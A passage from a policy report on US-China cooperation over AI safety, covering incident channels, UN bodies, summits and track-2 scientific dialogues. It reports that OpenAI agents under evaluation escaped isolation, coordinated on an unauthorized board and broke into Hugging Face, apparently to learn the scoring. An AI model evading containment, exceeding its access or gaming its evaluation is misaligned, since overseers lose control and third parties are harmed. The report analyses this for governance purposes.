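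In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for cybercrime cases, as part of a wider dialogue. The dialogue's successor under Trump met once, in 2017, and then lapsed. Kimmel warns generally that mechanisms that exist on paper can go unused.

Written notices can limit the damage when one side is unwilling to talk, although better equipment will not fix the unwillingness itself. A telephone call fails if the other side does not pick up, but a written notice can still inform someone who has orders not to reply. It also leaves a record that Beijing's leaders can read when they are ready.

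### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

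A duty to notify could have arisen at several points. The agents' use of the message board was already a failure of control, but it happened inside OpenAI, and neither government is likely to promise to report every test that goes wrong. The better trigger is the moment when somebody at OpenAI or Hugging Face realised whose agents had entered another organisation's systems. Bessent's phrase "serious incidents" involving a country's models would cover the break-in. Karson and Koh's definition probably would not, because the break-in did not endanger lives or require a large-scale response. A rule like the one from 1971 would have applied only if the agents had reached something that China might defend by force.

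There appears to be no public record of when OpenAI told federal officials about the break-in, or of what the US government knew during the attack. Without this information, it is unclear whether a hotline could have helped. If officials learned of the break-in from the company's public statement, they could have told Beijing only what was already public.

Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face. With an early warning, the Cyberspace Administration could have told them to replace their access keys and check their files for tampering. It could also have asked network operators to look for similar activity. Washington could have withheld details of how the agents got in until Hugging Face had fixed the vulnerability, because those details would have been as useful to attackers as to defenders.

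The warning would have mattered most if the agents had gone on to break into a Chinese company. Investigators there would have found hundreds of coordinated agents belonging to a leading American AI company, and some investigators would have suspected the US government. Washington could have explained the accident afterwards, but the explanation would have been much easier to believe if it had arrived before the Chinese company noticed anything.

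Hugging Face defended itself without help from officials. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team used an open model from China after the safeguards on closed American models blocked its work, according to Roytburg. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so the team didn't need to ask Beijing or the developer. Delangue's business depends on open models, which gives him a reason to stress the point. If his account is right, a company under attack may need more than a warning. The governments could also use the channel to relay a request for an AI company to lift its safeguards for a defender whose identity the company has confirmed.

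## How do the two countries treat AI safety in the UN and at the AI summits?

The United States and China discuss AI in international forums, where each wants other countries to use its technology and accept its view of how to govern it. In 2024 they supported each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations. Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has opposed much of the UN's work on AI, while China has backed it and founded an organization of its own.

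### Two resolutions in 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI in 2024, an American one on 21 March and a Chinese one on 1 July, both without a vote. The UK government later credited the US with "the first ever General Assembly resolution on artificial intelligence".

The American resolution is about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It encourages governments to write their own rules, invest in safeguards, and let users and outside experts report flaws, misuse and incidents. It also calls on governments to stop using any AI system that cannot operate in line with human rights law. That could apply to some Chinese surveillance, though the text names no country.

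China's resolution is about capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computing power to develop and use AI themselves. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and Beijing regards American export controls as discriminatory. In December 2024 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the country "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to China Daily (2024). By then he could cite a resolution with similar wording that the United States had co-sponsored.

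Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and each resolution included some of the other side's concerns. The Chinese resolution repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which American diplomats had pressed for, and the American one calls for help for developing countries. Fu called the two resolutions complementary. The United States co-sponsored the Chinese resolution only seven weeks after the two governments had complained about each other in Geneva.

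Co-sponsoring the resolutions showed that the two countries could draft together, but the texts required little of either. Both resolutions leave out military AI, and neither deals with the danger of losing control of an AI system, which both countries had acknowledged at Bletchley. They also did not require China to open its laboratories to outsiders or the United States to sell China chips.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

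Three more summits followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The hosts later dropped "safety" from the title, calling the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit and the New Delhi meeting the AI Impact Summit. The summit texts also moved away from safety.

The most specific summit statement came from Seoul, a week after the Geneva talks. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. Their examples included a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

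| Summit and text | United States | China | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024: leaders' declaration | Signed | Not among the ten countries that signed | China does not seem to have given one |
| Seoul, May 2024: ministers' statement on risk thresholds | Signed | Did not sign | China does not seem to have given one |
| Paris, February 2025: statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI | Refused | Signed | Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation and against partnerships with authoritarian governments |
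| New Delhi, February 2026: leaders' declaration | Signed | Signed | The text relies on voluntary measures, so it did not conflict with US opposition to global governance |

The Paris statement had about 60 supporters and focused on access, jobs and energy use. Britain also refused to sign it, but for nearly the opposite reason to the one Vance gave. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and had too little on national security. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. China's signature and the American refusal are therefore weak evidence of how concerned each country is about dangerous AI, although Vance did say he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

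Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. The United States and China then both endorsed the summit's declaration, the first summit text on AI that both had signed since Bletchley. Both could sign because the declaration required little beyond voluntary cooperation, and it contained much less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley text.

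China's choices are harder to explain than America's, which changed with the president. China signed at Bletchley, where the governments only described the risks, but did not sign in Seoul, where they began to discuss how much risk was too much. The Seoul process also grew out of a leaders' session dominated by American allies. Either reason would be enough to deter the Chinese government, which dislikes accepting rules that others have drafted.

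### Outside the network of safety institutes

The Seoul leaders also agreed to link the government bodies that test AI models. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, a few days after Biden and Xi met in Lima. The founding members were the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. The members run joint tests and compare methods so that each institute can interpret the others' results.

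China had no obvious body to send, because several ministries share responsibility for AI and much of the technical work takes place in universities and state-backed laboratories. In February 2025 some of those institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, presented a joint body in Paris called the China AI Safety and Development Association. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to, but it is a coalition of existing organisations and lacks the official standing of the British AI safety institute.

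The political problem would have remained even with a better-organised Chinese counterpart. People who test a model for dangerous abilities learn how to bring those abilities out, and the Americans had reason to keep such methods from a rival. The American member of the network has since become CAISI, whose duties include assessing whether Chinese models pose a security risk. It would be awkward for CAISI to investigate China's developers and work with their government in the same exercise.

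In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China's absence from the network matters less for models that Chinese companies release openly than for those they keep private, because a tester in London can download and examine an open model without asking the Chinese government. Members also can't learn what Chinese testers found before a model's release unless those testers publish it.

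### China builds its own organization

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chips and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative calls for human control of AI and for testing that depends on how risky a system is. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that keep other countries from developing AI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) traces China's new organization, WAICO, to the initiative's principles that states should decide for themselves how to use AI and that AI should be a global public good under the UN.

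China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Premier Li Qiang presented the idea at a conference in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in the same city on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. But WAICO is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, so the UN has no authority over it.

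The founders were mostly Asian and African countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and Nicaragua. By early August SESEC counted 37 members. None belonged to the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies, and India and South Korea had not joined either. The members are by no means all hostile to Washington. They include Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and Kenya, and Kenya also helped found the network of safety institutes.

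A Chinese centre quoted by SESEC estimated that nearly half of the world's population lives in the 37 countries. The true share is closer to two-fifths, and more than 40% of those people live in China. Few of the other members develop advanced models, so any WAICO rules for frontier developers would apply mainly to companies that China already regulates.

Writing such rules does not appear to be the organization's main purpose. Its founding agreement mentions reducing risks and promoting safe AI, but its three priorities are capacity-building, matching countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, and supporting the UN. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. This continues the work of China's 2024 resolution, which Beijing has also pursued inside the UN through a "Group of Friends" on capacity-building. China and Zambia chaired a meeting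 of that group in May 2026, attended by more than 120 representatives, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends* (2026).

WAICO's offer of training and cheap open models is worth more to a health ministry in Lusaka with no computing power and few engineers than a seminar on runaway AI. A sceptic would still see WAICO as a way to sell Chinese technology. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the United States, under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also wants other countries to adopt its technology and, with it, its standards.

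By the summer of 2026, the two offers were beginning to look like rival blocs. In June, at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, a senior State Department official presented a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" as an alternative to restrictive regulation (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, reported in August that the US was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. WAICO had 38 members by then.

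The organization is still getting started. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first member to ratify it.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN has set up two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research on AI's risks and benefits and publish a report each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings where governments discuss policy. Neither can impose rules on countries or inspect companies.

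The General Assembly created both in August 2025 without a vote. The United States could have requested one, as it did the same morning on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, which it alone opposed (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). It let the AI resolution pass, even though a month earlier the AI Action Plan had criticised international bodies that favour "burdensome regulations" and are open to Chinese influence.

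That tolerance did not last. In September 2025, a day before the dialogue's opening meeting, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and lost it by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The US representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the organisation should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). Newsday reported that US allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did China and Russia.

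China had welcomed both bodies from the start. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) called them "a significant step forward in global AI governance". After the February vote, China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which would leave its scientists less time to study the dangers of frontier models.

| UN step | United States | China |
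|---|---|---|
| Creation of the panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Did not block consensus | Supported it |
| Opening of the dialogue, September 2025 | Rejected global governance of AI the day before | Welcomed it |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |

The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China, unlike the United States, does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Beijing's support is genuine but easy to give, because China can usually count on many developing countries in the General Assembly and no UN body has the power to enter a Chinese laboratory. China tended to abstain in votes on military AI, where UN texts made more specific demands. A request from the panel for Chinese companies' test results would reveal more about China's support.

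The panel has still shown that it can be useful. In September 2026, as the General Assembly opened, the panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test and broken into Hugging Face. Officials in either country might distrust a report by the other country's company on its own accident, but the panel includes scientists from both countries, who serve in a personal capacity.

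### The Security Council session of September 2026

Unlike the General Assembly, the UN Security Council can bind every UN member. At its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). The meeting France called on 23 September 2026 was the Council's first about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

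Trump gave a speech against a "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, the heads of two leading American AI companies asked the Council for international rules.

Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to assess frontier models and verify that others were keeping their promises. Finally, they would set common testing standards and create a system of alerts about incidents that matter for global security. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) presents these as three areas for cooperation, while Roytburg describes them as successive steps.

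The first step on Amodei's list should be the easiest, because the United States and China already belong to the treaty that bans biological weapons. Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that he wanted to use AI to help enforce that treaty and hoped the UN would play a constructive part. But the two governments have started with the last step, alerts. This makes some sense because they distrust each other. A ban is of little use to either government unless it can check the other's compliance, while a warning about an accident can help even if neither has promised anything else.

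Altman called for systems to report and classify incidents quickly and accurately, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about new weaknesses and threats. These channels would be much broader than the line between Washington and Beijing, which as described so far would not include power grid operators. Altman added that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

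Two other speakers described what such a system would need. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents did. He was less enthusiastic about the rest of the companies' agenda, and said the main danger was that a few companies and countries would control powerful AI. Roytburg similarly argues that well-funded companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could most easily meet the extensive testing requirements they propose.

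No Chinese developer appears to have addressed the Council. Zhang (2026) had reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that both companies were expected to brief it, but accounts of the session mention only Altman, Amodei and Delangue from industry. Diplomats therefore heard what American companies would accept but had to guess about their Chinese competitors.

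Kratsios rejected the companies' request on behalf of the United States. He said worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to constrain it with a new global structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Fu Cong warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forced other countries to take sides, and he accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". His complaint closely matches the American letter reported in August. The meeting was called to discuss whether people could control AI, but both men spent much of their time on who should supply it to the world.

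Pakistan's foreign minister put human control first, but he also cautioned governments against using safety rules as "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. As a founding member of WAICO, Pakistan has an interest in making this argument, but the worry is reasonable. If the countries that already have frontier models write the tests that every new model must pass, countries that build them later will have to meet standards they did not help to set.

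*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the views of other leaders, even Xi. The United States was isolated on whether AI needs more rules, but less so on who should write them. For example, Russia's representative told the Council that each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

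### Do large forums help the bilateral talks?

Large forums help most by bringing the leaders together. Biden and Trump have met Xi a total of six times since November 2023, four of them around the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next meeting should happen at the G20. When neither president would have travelled to the other's capital, they could still meet at a summit they were both attending for other reasons.

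Forums can also do some of the technical work. If Bengio's panel proposed a definition of an incident and a scale of severity, American and Chinese officials could adopt both for their channel without either side appearing to give in to the other. This is harder because the US government voted against the panel and calls it an overreach. Bessent's team could hardly cite the panel, but it could still use the definition.

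Public forums could harm bilateral talks because each government uses them to address other audiences. At the UN, Chinese diplomats speak to developing countries that want chips and training, while American officials speak to voters and companies at home that dislike foreign rules. Negotiators may then carry the positions they took for those audiences into the bilateral talks. One sign of this is that Beijing wants to use the bilateral dialogue to give more countries a voice. But the effect seems small so far, since the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel in the same week that Trump denounced a globalist scheme and Fu denounced hegemony.

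None of these forums could replace the bilateral talks. China is not in the network of institutes, and the United States is not a member of WAICO. Both sit on the Security Council, but each has a veto, so the Council could bind frontier developers only after the two countries had agreed on what to require.

A deal between the United States and China would leave gaps. A line between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia, whose prime minister disclosed the OpenAI intrusion into the country's health statistics service on the day of the Council's session. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the UN's processes might eventually bring a US-China deal together with the agreements other groups of countries are making. Britain may try something similar sooner. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to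 seek a single set of global safety standards. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China, both members, could block this.

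## What have scientists and companies from both countries agreed on?

In October 2023, American and Chinese scientists met in England and signed a joint statement on the dangers of advanced AI, six months before officials of the two countries met in Geneva. The scientists have since agreed on far more than the officials have, which is easier because their agreements are not binding. Companies in both countries have also made promises. These should matter more, because companies decide what to build, but the companies have kept them unevenly.

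### Talking without a mandate

A professor can suggest an idea and drop it the next day, but if a diplomat suggests it, the other side may treat it as an offer. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such groups explore ideas instead of policies and leave governments "total deniability". He adds that serving officials don't have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every question, so they rely on outsiders for this.

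Unofficial talks can continue when official ones stop. Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS met in Munich in February 2025, less than a month after Biden left office, and had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026, according to CISS. In October 2025, when there were still no official AI talks, American and Chinese experts spent four days in Beijing discussing AI, chips, mobile networks and how the two governments could talk more, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

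### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. At each meeting, scientists and policy specialists spend a few days drafting a statement, which they sign in their own names.

| Meeting | Main worry | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Future systems that terrorists misuse or nobody can control | Registration of powerful models; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
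| Beijing, March 2024 | The same | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Governments that are not ready for an emergency | Joint contingency plans; proof of safety from developers; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by existing systems | Red lines that outsiders can verify; systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by criminals and terrorists | Tests before release; restricted access to dangerous abilities |

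The 19 people who signed at Ditchley Park wanted governments to shut down any system that crossed a "red line", along with all its copies. The text, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), leaves the lines themselves undefined. The scientists named five in Beijing, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out:

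1. **Replication and improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
2. **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
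5. **Deception.** No system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The other lines depend on the one against deception, because a test is useless if the model can hide what it can do. But "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave a lot open to interpretation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face by themselves, which at least came close to crossing the line on cyberattacks. Whether they crossed it depends on how much harm is "serious", and on whether a small attack proves that a system can carry out a large one. A regulator would need a figure in dollars and an agreed test. The scientists had asked for such tests to be ready before there was any real danger of a system crossing the lines.

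Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner ByteDance, signed in Beijing. No employee of a leading American developer appears on IDAIS's list for that meeting. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed in Venice.

The Venice statement is mostly about procedure. Its signatories wanted the developer of any model above a set level of ability to produce a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. They also asked governments to cooperate on safety separately from competing on capabilities (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024)).

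In Shanghai, the signatories wrote for the first time that some existing AI systems undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, points out that earlier statements had described most of the danger as still to come.

The London meeting opened ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the subject changed again, this time to cyberattacks. The scientists predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to organise the response. They also wanted the rules on testing and delayed release to rest on "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They mentioned loss of control,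 their main subject nine months earlier, only as a later risk.

The London statement is less sweeping than the early ones. It does not mention extinction or ask for a third of research budgets. Mythos probably explains much of this, but politics may too, since rival governments find it easier to act against terrorists who threaten them both than to restrain their own companies. The legal compact that the statement demands would still restrain companies, however. American and Chinese scientists have also worked together on biosecurity outside IDAIS. Yao and Princeton's Mengdi Wang are among the signatories of NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*.

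### Two glossaries instead of one

Former officials play a larger part in the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, which concern AI in national security. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, has led the American team. In 2023, Dong Ting of CISS joined the group working on terminology. According to the transcript in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* (2025), she recalled that everyone agreed on the need to manage risks but kept having to ask what exactly those risks were.

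The two teams wrote separate glossaries and compared them instead of negotiating common definitions, since a definition that both sides can accept is often too vague to show where they differ. The American half, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), shows how inconsistent usage can be even within one country. One US government document excludes missiles from "unmanned systems", while another defines a guided missile as an unmanned vehicle. If the two countries agreed to limit unmanned systems near Taiwan, they would still have to establish whether the limit covered missiles.

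In February 2025 the teams exchanged 20 terms about AI risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans define a catastrophic risk as one of permanent harm to at least 20% of a nation's people, or of at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment becoming unusable, even temporarily. A short blackout that stopped half of US infrastructure would meet this definition, but an engineered disease that killed ten million Americans would fall well short of the population threshold of about 68 million. These thresholds are strange, but they are specific enough for Chinese experts to dispute. The governments at Bletchley never defined the "catastrophic" harm they warned of, and officials who now need a definition of an "incident" could start with the glossaries.

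### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has brought scientists together to discuss the narrower question of what research would make AI safer. More than 100 people attended the first conference in April 2025, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chinese and American scientists also sit on the steering committee of the new edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

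The scientists divide the research into assessing risks, building systems that do what their designers specified, and keeping control of those systems in use. Their priorities include secure facilities for testing models and ways to estimate the risk of losing control of them, but the consensus doesn't oblige anyone to fund this work. It was probably easier to reach than the consensus on red lines, because people who disagree about regulation can still agree on what nobody knows how to measure.

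### Promises by companies and institutes

Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, though other Chinese companies joined later. The companies promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, to publish a framework for staying below it, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

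In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of domestic commitments that Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strikingly similar to the Seoul text. In both, companies commit to attacking their own models to find dangerous flaws, being open about what the models can do, and giving staff clear responsibility for safety. The Chinese commitments do not include the Seoul promise that would be hardest to keep, which is to stop if the danger becomes too great.

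The Chinese commitments changed in July 2025. Companies now promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields", which the text does not define, and to take part in international exchanges on safety. The commitments no longer explicitly mention AI agents, although 13 Chinese companies have signed separate commitments on agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. It is unclear whether DeepSeek still takes part. Concordia AI counted five new companies in addition to the original 17, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round.

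The China AI Safety and Development Association, the coalition of institutions that China presented in Paris in February 2025, launched the revised commitments. An official from China's economic planning commission confirmed at the same event that the government supported the association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) argues that Beijing backed it mainly to have a place in international discussions. The paper notes that China's leaders have expressed concern about safety but care more, for now, about growth. The association has since moved on to practical subjects, and in July 2026 it held a closed-door session on testing and standards for AI in critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

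The most detailed Chinese document is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It is voluntary guidance that gives developers two kinds of threshold, an early warning and a red line. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, self-replication, scheming against human overseers and AI research that runs out of control. Researchers then tested 18 leading models against these thresholds.

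### Have the companies kept their word?

AI Frontiers found in 2025 that companies around the world had kept the Seoul commitments unevenly and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, including Zhipu, even though its chief executive had also personally signed the Beijing red lines.

American companies have done better at publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published and expanded theirs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But the institute thinks the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

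The most important Seoul promise is the promise to stop, and Anthropic has weakened its version. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). The Future of Life Institute still credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and good tests, but wants it to reverse changes in the new version of its policy. Competitors in either country are unlikely to promise to stop unilaterally if a company with Anthropic's reputation will not.

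The Future of Life Institute also noticed that the five companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. This supports the London scientists' view that promises need to be backed by law. Chinese companies already have to satisfy regulators before they release a model, so they may see little benefit in publishing a voluntary framework too.

Comparing companies by what they publish is not entirely fair, because a Chinese company that publishes nothing may still be testing its models. China's industry alliance has collected 43 common practices from its signatories, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to show what any one company does. Outsiders can get some of the missing information by testing models they can download or pay to use. Concordia AI launched a new version of its public monitoring service in July 2026 and reported that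 several models had crossed a key risk threshold (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*).

### From unofficial ideas to official texts

The best case that unofficial talks have had influence concerns nuclear weapons. A few weeks before the Geneva meeting, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the American and Chinese teams agreed on human control over "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". About seven months later, Biden and Xi affirmed nearly the same thing in Lima, and Kahl has proudly pointed out the similarity.

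The similar wording is more telling than the timing. The unofficial teams, like the two presidents later, mentioned only the decision itself and not the broader Western formula. They may have found the limit of what Beijing would accept before the diplomats did, or the Chinese experts may have known the limit all along and stayed within it. Officials had already been negotiating for months when Brookings published, so the experts cannot take all the credit.

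Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the talks, credited a common glossary for the progress on nuclear weapons. That is hard to believe, because the first glossary came out at the end of August 2024, less than three months before the Lima meeting.

The only evidence for other possible cases is timing. Xiao Qian of CISS proposed better communication about major AI incidents in an essay written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel that September. But the Americans brought the proposal to New York, and the scientists in Venice had called for incident reporting two years before. Many people had the idea, and there is no public evidence of whose version the officials read.

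Zhang, who helped found IDAIS, has said that many governments, "including China", used its statements when they wrote policies and regulations (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*), but he did not name a policy. Some Chinese texts contain similar ideas. For example, China's latest AI safety framework covers deception and self-improvement (cited in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026), but nobody has documented a link to the red lines.

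Xi spoke of "loss of control" of AI in July 2026, his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. DigiChina cautions that he may not mean the same thing by it as safety researchers do. If scientists did influence him, that influence may have come from within China. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned publicly three months later that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. It is not known whether he also told the Politburo this.

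In one clear case, unofficial advice failed. Before the Geneva talks, Brookings suggested that officials discuss military AI, attacks on hospitals and power grids, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes, but the officials announced no agreement on any of these. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, now calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations because diplomats had not prepared for it.

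### Are the right people in the room?

Hass says he has met scepticism about track 2 talks both inside government and since leaving it. One complaint is that organisers invite people who already agree. This fairly describes IDAIS, whose founders have repeatedly signed statements with many of the same colleagues. If everyone at a meeting fears runaway AI, their consensus is weak evidence of what the people who stayed away think. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed the first four statements. Some of the research in favour of such meetings also comes from people involved in them. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) calls them a promising way to reduce large risks, and Heide now runs the organisation behind IDAIS.

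The complaint applies less to Brookings and Tsinghua, whose separate glossaries are meant to record disagreement. IDAIS could answer the complaint by inviting a few people who think the danger is exaggerated and publishing their dissent.

The other complaint is that participants lack influence at home. Edelman accepts that a track 2 group will never have better access than officials, and says it should be judged on whether it has better ideas. But some participants do have access. Wei Kai, who signed the Shanghai statement, works at the state-backed institute that promotes the Chinese industry commitments. The scientists also presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials after the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. Officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. IDAIS's summaries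 of its first four meetings mention no such session with senior American officials. The scientists may now find it easier to get a hearing in Beijing than in Washington, where the administration has rejected most of their proposals.

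## When can rivals gain from cooperating on safety?

The two governments have so far agreed mainly on measures that require little of them. Whether a more demanding agreement would benefit both depends on how much damage an AI accident would do, how much a lead in AI is worth, and how far each side trusts the other. A simple game theory model shows how these factors interact.

### Careful or fast

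Suppose each country can develop AI either carefully, testing every model thoroughly and holding back any that fail, or fast. The payoffs are in arbitrary points that stand for wealth, military power and whatever else a government wants from AI. If both countries are careful, each gets 5. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and its rival gets 2. If both are fast, neither pulls ahead, so each gets 5.

Going fast also risks an accident that hurts both countries equally, such as losing control of a powerful system. The chance of an accident is zero if both countries are careful, 15% if one goes fast and 20% if both do. Each country loses L points in an accident, so a country that goes fast alone can expect 8 − 0.15L points on average.

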